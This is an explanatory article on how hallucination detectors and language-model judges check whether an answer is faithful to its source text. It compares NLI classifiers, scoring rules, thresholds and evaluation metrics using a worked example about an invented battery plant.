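# How tools detect hallucinations in language-model answers, and why they disagree

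## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to its source?

Hallucination detection is the automatic checking of a language model's text for unsupported statements. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce fluent prose whether or not the information behind it is sound, so companies that use them to answer customers or summarise records often check the output with a second program, called a detector. The detector takes in the answer, and usually the text the answer should be based on, and returns a score or a label. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74 methods for evaluating hallucination. Two detectors often disagree about the same answer, partly because people mean different things by "hallucination".

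### Answering from a given text

In summarisation, a model writes a shorter version of a document, and that document is the answer's source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages relevant to a user's question, for instance from a company's manuals, and the model writes its answer from those passages, which are the source. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, developed RAG for models that otherwise rely on their parameters, the numbers fixed in training. It is hard to show where a fact stored only in parameters came from, or to update it.

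A model given a source in its prompt can still mix in what it learned in training. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news and described local businesses. Human annotators marked at least one hallucination in 43% of the responses, although every prompt included the source.

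### Faithful and factual

An answer is faithful (vendors often say "grounded") if its source supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of hard-to-judge summaries with human labels, points out that people use "hallucination" for a failure of either kind. It gives an example in which the passage reads "water has a smell", so the statement "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful.

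Faithfulness and truth can also conflict when the source is wrong. Qi and colleagues imagine a source that gives the title of the album "1989" as "1988". A model that copies the error is faithful to the source but wrong, while one that corrects it is unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, *HalluLens* counts the answer as a hallucination.

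A measure of faithfulness can mark a true statement as an error if the source doesn't support it. The main argument for this is that a reader can check an answer against its source. *TRUE* (2022), which brought eleven labelled datasets under one definition, requires a text to be faithful to its source regardless of outside facts, because judgments about the wider world vary with a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues give a more practical reason in *RT4CHART* (2026). If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the current policy document, because plans differ and change, and what the model learned in training may be out of date.

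*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "grounding violation" for any answer that a system gives without support from its own documents, even if the answer is correct. Models can often answer questions about public facts correctly from memory, and a test that only checks correctness cannot detect the violation in those cases. When the model's memory fails, the same behaviour produces a confident fabrication.

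An early large study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), found that unsupported additions were rarely true. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the hallucinations that added information from outside the article were wrong. The 90% figure is a poor guide to what a 2026 model adds, because the systems tested are several generations older than today's language models, and even among them, the one with extensive pretraining added more true facts than the others.

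The same study contains the best argument against strictness. Its annotators also checked summaries written by BBC journalists and marked hallucinations in 77% of them. A journalist summarizing an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President will write "President Obama" even if the article doesn't connect the two. Maynez and colleagues concluded that background knowledge is acceptable in a summary if the result is factual, and noted that researchers had no consensus on this. Strictness has other drawbacks, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their own detector. The detector can flag true statements when the retrieved passages are incomplete, and it can miss errors that a model copies from incorrect passages.

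Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute disagreements over what counts as a hallucination to unstated assumptions. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would probably call the reply a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. For a company's RAG system, the retrieved passages usually count as the truth and override the model's memory. Published work is often less explicit. *TRUE* treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms, so a reader who sees "factual" in a paper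 on detectors has to look up which property the annotators judged.

### Contradiction and lack of support

An answer can depart from its source by contradicting it or by adding something the source neither confirms nor rules out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds a claim that can't be checked against the article.

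Yu and colleagues work through a longer example, in which the source is a set of rules for a free trial. The trial lasts 14 days, only new users are eligible, they must verify their identity, and eligible users may ask for one seven-day extension. The answer makes five claims, a claim being a single statement that can be checked by itself. Two of them, that verification is unnecessary and that the policy covers all users, contradict the rules. A third, that the trial includes priority email support, has no basis in them. The fourth correctly gives the length as 14 days. The fifth, that verified new users can get a one-time extension, is also correct, but a checker has to combine three sentences of the source to confirm it. Under the rule that Yu and colleagues apply, a single contradicted or unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful.

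Answers seem to add unsupported information more often than they contradict the source. Niu and colleagues found more baseless information than conflict in the responses they studied, especially in question answering. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives counts from the same corpus for three small models from 2023. Of 1,959 responses from Mistral 7B, 915 contained baseless information, 709 contained a conflict, and some contained both. The gap was wider for the two Llama 2 models.

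The terms for the two faults are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Many papers use "intrinsic" for contradiction and "extrinsic" for addition. Maynez and colleagues, who drew the distinction for summaries, used "intrinsic" slightly differently, to mean a misuse of material from the source. In their example, a summary calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article names him only as a candidate, so the article neither confirms the claim nor exactly denies it. Bang and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for conflict with the model's training data and use "intrinsic" for both contradictions of the input and additions to it.

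| Work | Statement that contradicts the source | Statement that the source does not support |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | intrinsic hallucination | extrinsic hallucination |
| Niu and colleagues | conflict | baseless information |
| Yu and colleagues | contradicted | baseless |
| *TRUE* | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Bang and colleagues | intrinsic hallucination | intrinsic hallucination |
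| Liu and colleagues | hallucination | "unknown", not a hallucination by itself |

The last row matters most in practice. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen authority. If the source is the only authority, they would label the claim about email support "unknown", while Yu and colleagues would count it as a violation.

### A plant in Vantaa

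Ordinary paraphrase puts pressure on all of these definitions. Take an invented source of two sentences:

> The Vantaa plant opened in 2011 and employs 240 people. It makes batteries for buses.

A model that has to describe the plant from this source writes:

> The plant, in Finland, opened in 2011. It employs about 250 people and makes vehicle batteries.

The opening date matches the source, but the country comes from outside knowledge. The source never mentions Finland, though the addition is true because Vantaa is a Finnish city. Niu and colleagues had their annotators mark such additions as hallucinations (their example is a restaurant that supposedly takes credit cards) and tag them "implicit_true", so that users with less strict standards could ignore them. Maynez and colleagues do not count an addition as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document. Under that definition,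 whether "Finland" follows from "Vantaa" depends on how much geography the reader is allowed to use.

The source gives a headcount of 240, and the answer gives "about 250". That is close enough for most purposes, though perhaps not for ordering each person a safety helmet. A check that compares digits will flag 250 because the number does not appear in the source.

"Vehicle batteries" is a generalisation that follows logically from the source, because a bus is a vehicle. But it may lead readers to think of cars, which the source doesn't cover.

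Even careful people miss details like these. When Yu and colleagues rechecked part of the RAGTruth corpus, they marked 3,540 spans of text that the original annotators had not. Of these, 39% were unsupported generalisations, 25% were errors in numbers or logic, and 8% drew on prior knowledge. One response described an outbreak among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, as affecting "100 passengers and 5 crew". The Vantaa answer is a milder case, which a person or the designer of a detector could reasonably call faithful or unfaithful.

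### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates supported answers from unsupported ones. Suppose a detector gives the Vantaa answer 0.62 on a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The answer passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.7. Detectors also differ in whether a high score means more support or less. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both of the existing detectors they compared with their method, but unfaithful answers were those scoring below it on Vectara's detector and above it on SelfCheckGPT.

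To measure a detector, researchers have people label a set of answers, treat those labels as correct, and compare the detector's results with them. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are unfaithful, the base rate is 20%. A detector might flag 16 of those 20, along with 12 of the 80 faithful answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Faithful answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
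| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

All the usual measures are calculated from these four inner cells. The right-hand column below gives the results for a useless detector that never flags anything.

| Measure | Calculation | This detector | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall: share of unfaithful answers flagged | 16 / 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity: share of faithful answers left alone | 68 / 80 | 85% | 100% |
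| Precision: share of flagged answers that are unfaithful | 16 / 28 | 57% | undefined |
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (16 + 68) / 100 | 84% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of sensitivity and specificity | (80% + 85%) / 2 | 82.5% | 50% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80) | 0.67 | 0 |

The working detector scores only four points higher than the useless one on plain accuracy, because four fifths of the answers were faithful, but 32.5 points higher on balanced accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) analyses balanced accuracy under the name macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy a detector would have if both classes were the same size. Guessing scores 50% on balanced accuracy, whatever the proportion of faithful answers.

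Precision and F1, however, depend on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are unfaithful. If the same detector checks 1,000 answers of which only 40 are unfaithful, it catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 144 of the 960 faithful ones. Precision drops from 57% to 18% and F1 from 0.67 to 0.30, while sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy stay the same. When two datasets have different base rates, a difference in F1 therefore partly reflects the datasets.

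F1 also depends on which class a paper treats as the one to find. The 0.67 above is for finding unfaithful answers. For finding faithful ones, the same 100 verdicts give a precision of 68/72, a recall of 68/80 and an F1 of 0.89. Macro F1 avoids this choice by computing F1 for each class and taking the unweighted average, which is 0.78 here. The detector that flags nothing gets 0.44. Macro F1 still changes with the base rate. Opitz warns that a second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the two averages. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5, though on these 100 answers the second gives 0.79.

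Unlike the measures so far, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfaithful answers caught against the share of faithful answers wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful answer a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *TRUE* uses AUROC as its main measure because it allows comparison of detectors whose scores are on different scales.

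A detector that ranks answers well is of limited use to a company that must release or block each one, because the company also has to choose a threshold. Using nine of the datasets from *TRUE*, Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, set each detector's threshold on eight datasets and measured plain accuracy on the ninth. The detector Q2 ranked third by average AUROC but first by average accuracy.

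In those results, BLEURT, a model that rates generated text, had nearly the same AUROC on two sets of news summaries (0.65 and 0.67), but its accuracy was 89.8% on the first and 18.4% on the second. According to *TRUE*, 10.2% of the summaries in the first set and 81.6% in the second are faithful, so a detector that called every summary unfaithful would get exactly the same accuracies. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both sets.

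## How do trained classifiers score an answer against its source?

Most trained classifiers build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case it is neutral. It entails the hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, a looser standard than in formal logic. Entailment is also directional. "I am in California" entails "I am in the United States", but not the other way round. A detector built on NLI treats the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and usually counts both contradiction and neutrality as lack of support.

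Early attempts, which gave an NLI model the whole source and the whole answer at once, worked poorly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite a test in which such models reached 52% accuracy on summaries, barely better than guessing. They argue that NLI models handle documents badly because the models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although no sentence in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

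### From sentence pairs to one score

*SummaC* addresses this by comparing sentences with sentences. The simpler of its two detectors, SummaC-ZS, needs no training beyond that of its NLI model and works as follows.

1. Split the source into M sentences and the answer into N sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair. This gives M × N numbers, where E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails answer sentence j.
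3. For each answer sentence, keep only the highest of its M probabilities, the one from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average the N numbers that remain.

As a formula:

> score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

For the three-sentence summary above, the best-support values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the score is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985.

The Vantaa answer has two sentences and so does its source, which makes four pairs. These scores are illustrative:

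| Source sentence | "The plant, in Finland, opened in 2011." | "It employs about 250 people and makes vehicle batteries." |
|---|---|---|
| "The Vantaa plant opened in 2011 and employs 240 people." | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| "It makes batteries for buses." | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Best support | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The sentence about Finland scores high because the source confirms the year and most readers would accept the country. The sentence about staff and batteries scores low against both source sentences because the headcount is in one and the batteries are in the other. The two answer sentences score 0.90 and 0.34, and the mean is 0.62, so the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that took the minimum instead would give the answer 0.34 and flag it, even with the same NLI model, four probabilities and threshold.

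Taking the minimum matches Yu and colleagues' rule that one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. The mean can hide such a claim. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence answer score 0.98 and the tenth is a fabrication scoring 0.04, the mean is still 0.89. But the minimum wrongly flags more answers as they get longer, because the NLI model only has to score one faithful sentence too low. If the model wrongly puts a faithful sentence below the threshold 5% of the time, independently for each sentence, the minimum flags 40% of faithful ten-sentence answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

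Laban and colleagues tried several ways of combining the sentence scores on six sets of labelled news summaries. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the mean, 69.1% with the maximum and 68.8% with the minimum. Summaries in these sets usually have three sentences or fewer, so dilution could do little harm. The result is therefore weak evidence for averaging sentence scores over a long RAG answer.

Keeping only the best-supporting source sentence also makes the score sensitive to a single outlier. The other detector in *SummaC*, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all M probabilities for an answer sentence. It sorts them into 50 equal bins from 0 to 1, counts the probabilities in each, and combines the counts into a sentence score using 50 learned weights. Laban and colleagues fitted the weights on 10,000 summaries, some with planted errors. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.4%, but the score became somewhat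 less transparent because a low value no longer points to one missing piece of support.

Whether comparing single sentences improved the score depended on the NLI model. With a model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, SummaC-ZS scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking collection, it scored 72.1% both ways, and 73.1% when it compared each answer sentence with the whole source. Later designs mostly still split the answer but gave the classifier more of the source at a time.

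### Longer passages and made-to-order training data

AlignScore (2023) uses the same arithmetic as SummaC-ZS but splits the source into chunks of about 350 words, always at a sentence boundary. The whole Vantaa source fits into one chunk, so the sentence about staff and batteries would be compared with both facts at once. It might score 0.60 instead of 0.34, with the remaining doubt coming from "about 250", and the answer would pass under both the mean and the minimum. AlignScore's training data is also broader, with 4.7 million examples from several tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and summarisation. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets, *MiniCheck* (2024) reports an average balanced accuracy of 70.4% for AlignScore and 67.9% for SummaC-ZS.

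Training data was the harder problem because people label errors slowly. Researchers had been making their own examples by editing good summaries, for instance by swapping names and numbers or negating sentences. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) objected that such edits cover only the errors their rules can produce. They had summarisation models of five sizes write summaries of news articles, then had a much larger language model, Google's FLAN-PaLM 540B, label each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced 1.4 million labelled examples, in which any errors came from the summarisation models themselves. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, and 14% of the largest model's.

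Gekhman and colleagues then trained T5-11B, a model about a fiftieth the size of the labeller, on these examples and on ANLI, an NLI collection designed to be difficult for models. The resulting model had an average AUROC of 0.878 on five sets of summaries, compared with 0.849 for the labeller and 0.827 for T5-11B trained on ANLI alone. It probably outscored the labeller because it had specialised, having seen over a million examples of this one task.

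A second experiment supports their complaint about edited summaries. Gekhman and colleagues trained T5-11B on 100,000 examples from each of several methods, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and tested it on summaries of BBC articles. AUROC was 0.651 with training only on FactCC, which relies on rule-based edits, compared with 0.857 with TrueTeacher's examples and 0.850 with ANLI.

*MiniCheck* returned to artificial examples but designed them to address two weaknesses of earlier classifiers, which tended to miss one unsupported fact among several supported ones and struggled when the evidence for a fact lay in more than one sentence. GPT-3.5 first breaks a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For a claim that the Vantaa plant is older than one in Turku, the pair might give the opening year of each plant. GPT-4 then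 writes a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and further documents that each leave one sentence out, which should not. Because the same claim appears with and without its full evidence, a classifier can't succeed by learning what a suspicious claim looks like.

Of the documents meant to lack support, 53% supported the claim anyway, and a check by GPT-4 removed them. Another set of examples uses real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges what the remainder still supports.

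Three researchers checked 40 examples of each kind and found 80% and 78% of the labels correct. Despite the labeling errors, MiniCheck-FT5, a model with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact after training on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Without the synthetic examples, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 59.9%. Simpler prompts for generating training data worked less well. One model trained on errors that GPT-4 had simply inserted into summary sentences did worse than guessing on claims whose evidence was spread across several sentences.

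A larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, followed in August 2024, according to project notes mirrored by Ecosyste.ms. PromptLayer's *Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* lists 7.7 billion parameters and the same numbers of ANLI and synthetic examples. The synthetic examples came from a different model, Llama-3.1-405B. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes the classifier's lead over much bigger models to data selection. The classifier takes a document and one sentence and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* advises splitting the document only if it exceeds 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read).

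Bespoke Labs reports that its model has 77.4% accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 74.7% for MiniCheck-FT5. The difference is not a clean measure of progress, because the benchmark gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, in the same month.

### A single number or marked words

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, offers a family of classifiers called HHEM. Each classifier takes a source and an answer and returns a score from 0, meaning the source doesn't support the answer, to 1, meaning it fully supports it. In its tests, Vectara counts an answer that scores 0.5 or lower as a hallucination.

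Vectara trained HHEM-1.0, a now outdated model from late 2023, on NLI data and then on three collections of fact-checking pairs and paraphrases. It could read only 512 tokens of source and answer together. HHEM-2.1-Open (2024), which anyone can download, has no fixed length limit. HHEM-2.3, a later commercial version, covers 11 languages, and Vectara also uses it for its public leaderboard of hallucination rates.

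Two versions of HHEM can give the same summary opposite verdicts. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a passage that describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* and names some of the actors. A summary of it adds a director and two writers. The older open model scored the summary 0.98 and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26, so upgrading the model would have changed the verdict from supported to unsupported.

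Scores near the middle need careful interpretation too. On Vectara's list of sample outputs, HHEM-2.1-Open scores "I am in United States" at 0.65 when the source reads "I am in California". The inference is valid, but a cautious company with a threshold of 0.7 would flag it. The inference from Vantaa to Finland is similar.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives each token of the answer its own probability of being unsupported, so readers don't have to search for the words behind a single score. Kovács and Recski trained two sizes of ModernBERT, a compact model that reads text in both directions, on the spans that human annotators had marked in RAGTruth. The classifier reads the source, the question and the answer in one pass. A rule then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span.

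On the Vantaa answer, suppose "in" gets 0.58, "Finland" 0.81, "about" 0.41, "250" 0.77 and every other token less than 0.3. The output is two marked spans, "in Finland" and "250". A high score here indicates a likely hallucination, the reverse of HHEM. The usual evaluation flags the whole answer if any span is marked. This is even stricter than taking the minimum over sentences, because a single token can get the answer flagged.

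A classifier's score depends as much on its training labels as on its arithmetic. RAGTruth's hallucination labels include true additions that the source doesn't state, and Kovács and Recski trained their classifier simply to distinguish supported from hallucinated text. A classifier trained this way will tend to mark "Finland" as hallucinated. One trained on NLI data, where entailment includes what a typical reader would infer, is more likely to accept it.

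### Releases in 2026

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (May 2026) describes later versions of LettuceDetect for seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) releases two models that also check program code and the output of software tools. The smaller, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, still labels tokens. The larger, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, is a small language model that lists the unsupported phrases and gives each a type, such as "contradiction" or "fabricated reference". A program then searches the answer for each phrase to find its position.

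Kovács and colleagues trained their models on RAGTruth, PsiloQA and new examples. PsiloQA contains answers in 14 languages with the errors marked, and about half of the new examples contain planted errors. A language model proposes a small replacement in a correct answer, a program makes the change, and the changed characters become the label. This precision is useful in code, where the label for a call to a nonexistent function covers only the invented name and not the correct code around it. On RAGTruth, whose errors are natural, the larger model reached an F1 of 0.818 for whole answers, compared with 0.792 for the best LettuceDetect model of 2025.

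Lin, Hong and colleagues (June 2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, try to get more from existing labels instead of making new ones. They first train a model to give nearly the same internal representation to an example and its paraphrase, but clearly different ones to a supported and an unsupported claim about the same document. A small classifier then uses these representations to decide whether a claim is supported. They aim to make the verdict depend on the document and stay the same when the wording changes.

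| Detector | Parameters | Training data | Source text it reads at a time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS (2021) | 60 million | 371,000 NLI pairs | one sentence | one score per answer |
| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 4.7 million examples from several tasks | about 350 words | score from 0 to 1 |
| TrueTeacher (2023) | 11 billion | 1.4 million machine-labelled summaries, plus ANLI | a news article | one score per summary |
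| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic examples, 21,000 from ANLI | about 500 words | score from 0 to 1 per sentence |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 7.7 billion | 14,000 synthetic examples, 21,000 from ANLI | up to 32,000 tokens | 0 or 1 per sentence |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (2024) | 0.1 billion | not named on the model card | no fixed limit | score from 0 to 1 |
| LettuceDetect (2025) | 150 or 396 million | RAGTruth | 4,096 tokens, with question and answer | probability per token, joined into spans |
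| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base (2026) | 307 million | 145,250 examples: 66,368 newly built, about half of them with planted errors, and the rest from RAGTruth and PsiloQA | 8,192 tokens, with question and answer | marked spans |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (2026) | 2 billion | the same | 32,768 tokens, with question and answer | marked spans with error types |

### Cost and speed

The main attraction of these models is their low price. *MiniCheck* reports that checking the 13,000 claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $107 with GPT-4 and $165 with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. MiniCheck-FT5 checked them for 24 cents of rented computing time, less than 1/400 of the GPT-4 cost. These figures are from early 2024, and a comparison with today's cheaper language models would need new ones.

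Speed depends on how many times the classifier has to run. SummaC-ZS compares every pair of sentences, so a source of 33 sentences and an answer of ten require 330 comparisons. On one graphics processor, it processed about 430 news summaries a minute. LettuceDetect reads everything in one pass and handles 30 to 60 answers a second. Bespoke Labs advertises about 200 milliseconds per check for its *Bespoke MiniCheck*, but each check covers one sentence, so ten sentences take about two seconds unless they run in parallel. In Vectara's own test, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds for a 4,096-token source on a consumer graphics card, while the RAGAS toolkit, with GPT-4 as its judge, took up to 35 seconds. HHEM-2.1-Open can run without a graphics card. It uses less than 600 megabytes of memory and checks 2,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor.

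A company that downloads a classifier can also keep it unchanged indefinitely. When Vectara repeated published tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as detectors, the precision and recall it measured were nearly the reverse of the published ones. Vectara suspects that OpenAI updated the models in the meantime.

### Facts in several places

Combining evidence remains difficult for all of these designs. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about airlines. A summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That sentence contains four facts, and the source supports three. The expert in the interview disagrees about labour but concedes the point about weather, saying "Weather, I understand." To catch the error, a classifier has to separate the facts, connect remarks by two speakers and recognise the concession.

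MiniCheck-FT5 splits the source into chunks of about 500 words, scores a sentence against each chunk and keeps the best score, so it cannot combine facts from different chunks. In the free-trial example of Yu and colleagues, the claim that verified new users can get an extension rests on three sentences. If these were scattered through a long policy document, no single chunk would support the claim, and the detector would flag a correct statement. Models that read 32,000 tokens avoid this splitting, but LLM-AggreFact is a poor test of how well they use the longer context. According to *MiniCheck*, the benchmark's original ten datasets do not require a checker to combine evidence from widely separated passages or from different documents.

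HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed limit on source length, but it can still be less accurate on long sources. It derives from a model that was trained mainly on short texts. For summaries of interviews, Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports a balanced accuracy of 71.6% when the source is under 4,608 characters and 62.6% when it is longer. HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78%. On summaries of council meetings, however, the open model improved from 63.4% to 78.6% as the sources got longer, so length alone cannot explain the drop on interviews. Vectara ran this test to show the advantages of its paid product.

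A sentence-level classifier scores the Vantaa answer's "It employs about 250 people" without the context that identifies "it". *MiniCheck* tested whether it helped to have GPT-4 first rewrite such sentences to stand alone. Average accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly for every detector, perhaps because a classifier can infer what "it" refers to when the source text is about one plant.

Checking an answer against its source is harder when the answer is a code fix, because a correct fix consists largely of new code that appears nowhere in the source. Kovács and colleagues ran several older classifiers on 2,015 coding answers, half of them with planted errors. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, the same as if it had flagged every answer. HHEM-2.1-Open caught 86% of the faulty answers, also with a precision of 0.50, so it flagged correct answers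 about as often as faulty ones. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B had an F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.67 for MiniCheck and 0.63 for HHEM, but it had trained on errors that the same procedure had planted in other projects.

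## How do language-model judges score an answer?

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives its instructions, the source and the answer in a prompt. It needs no special training, and a company can change what counts as an error by editing a sentence in the prompt. Some judges read the whole answer and return one verdict. Others split it into claims, check each one and report the share that the source supports. An answer can pass under one procedure and fail under the other even if the model labels every claim the same way both times.

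### One verdict for the whole answer

In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) tested an early prompt for judging whole summaries. They asked a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 whether a summary was consistent with an article, explained that the article must support all the information in the summary, and requested a yes or no. In another version of the prompt, they told the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. The model sometimes replied "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent" instead, and they counted both as inconsistent. "Mostly consistent" would be a sensible reply to the Vantaa answer, so the verdict would depend on how that reply was counted.

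The FACTS Grounding benchmark ranks language models by how faithfully they respond to requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote seven prompts for the benchmark's judges and chose, for each judge, the prompt that produced the closest agreement with human labels on 402 responses. The prompt chosen for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro has the judge label each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, which covers greetings and opinions. For each supported sentence, the judge must quote an excerpt that fully entails it. The judge is told to be strict and not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". A response is judged inaccurate if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

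Under this prompt, the Vantaa answer's first sentence is probably unsupported, because no excerpt mentions Finland. But a judge might consider Vantaa's location trivial. The label covers the whole sentence, so if the judge marks it unsupported, the correct opening date is marked unsupported too.

A vague answer can get a perfect score if judges check only whether its claims are supported. For example, if a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a reply that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges contains nothing false. The FACTS judges therefore also check whether a response does what the user asked, and a response counts as inaccurate if all of them reject it for failing to do so. This check lowered the models' final scores by 1% to 5%.

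The original benchmark averaged the results of three judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with a revised prompt and two newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 320 responses with human labels, both new judges had a macro F1 of about 0.65. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught, out of 68 | Faithful responses wrongly flagged, out of 252 |
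|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the responses that each judge flagged were faithful according to the human labels. Both judges are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Counting the supported claims

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method that scores an answer claim by claim. Ragas, also written RAGAS, is a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, and it computes its faithfulness score in three steps.

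1. A language model reads the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer.
2. The model reads the source and the list of statements. For each statement, it explains briefly whether the source supports it, then gives a yes or no.
3. A program divides the number of supported statements by the total.

As a formula:

> F = |V| / |S|

|S| is the number of statements, and |V| is the number that received a yes. The Vantaa answer splits naturally into four statements. Suppose the judge accepts "about 250" for 240 but does not infer the country.

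| Claim | Does the source support it? | Does the source contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant is in Finland. | no | no |
| The plant opened in 2011. | yes | no |
| The plant employs about 250 people. | yes | no |
| The plant makes vehicle batteries. | yes | no |

Three of the four claims have support, so F = 3/4 = 0.75. A company with a threshold of 0.7 would release the answer. The answer is unfaithful with the same four labels under the FACTS rule, which fails a response for one unsupported claim.

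The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. If it adds a fifth claim, "The plant makes batteries", the score rises to 4/5, or 0.80. If it keeps the first sentence whole, as "The plant in Finland opened in 2011", only two of three claims have support, so the score drops to 0.67 and the answer fails the 0.7 threshold. The all-or-nothing rule gives the same verdict in every case.

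Other toolkits use the same formula but test claims differently. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes a metric that divides the number of truthful claims by the total, but counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the source. By that test, the Vantaa answer scores 1.0. Elsewhere, DeepEval's documentation says that a true claim missing from the retrieved text is unfaithful, which doesn't fit that definition. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a tracing-software company, counts a claim only if the documents state or directly imply it, as Ragas does.

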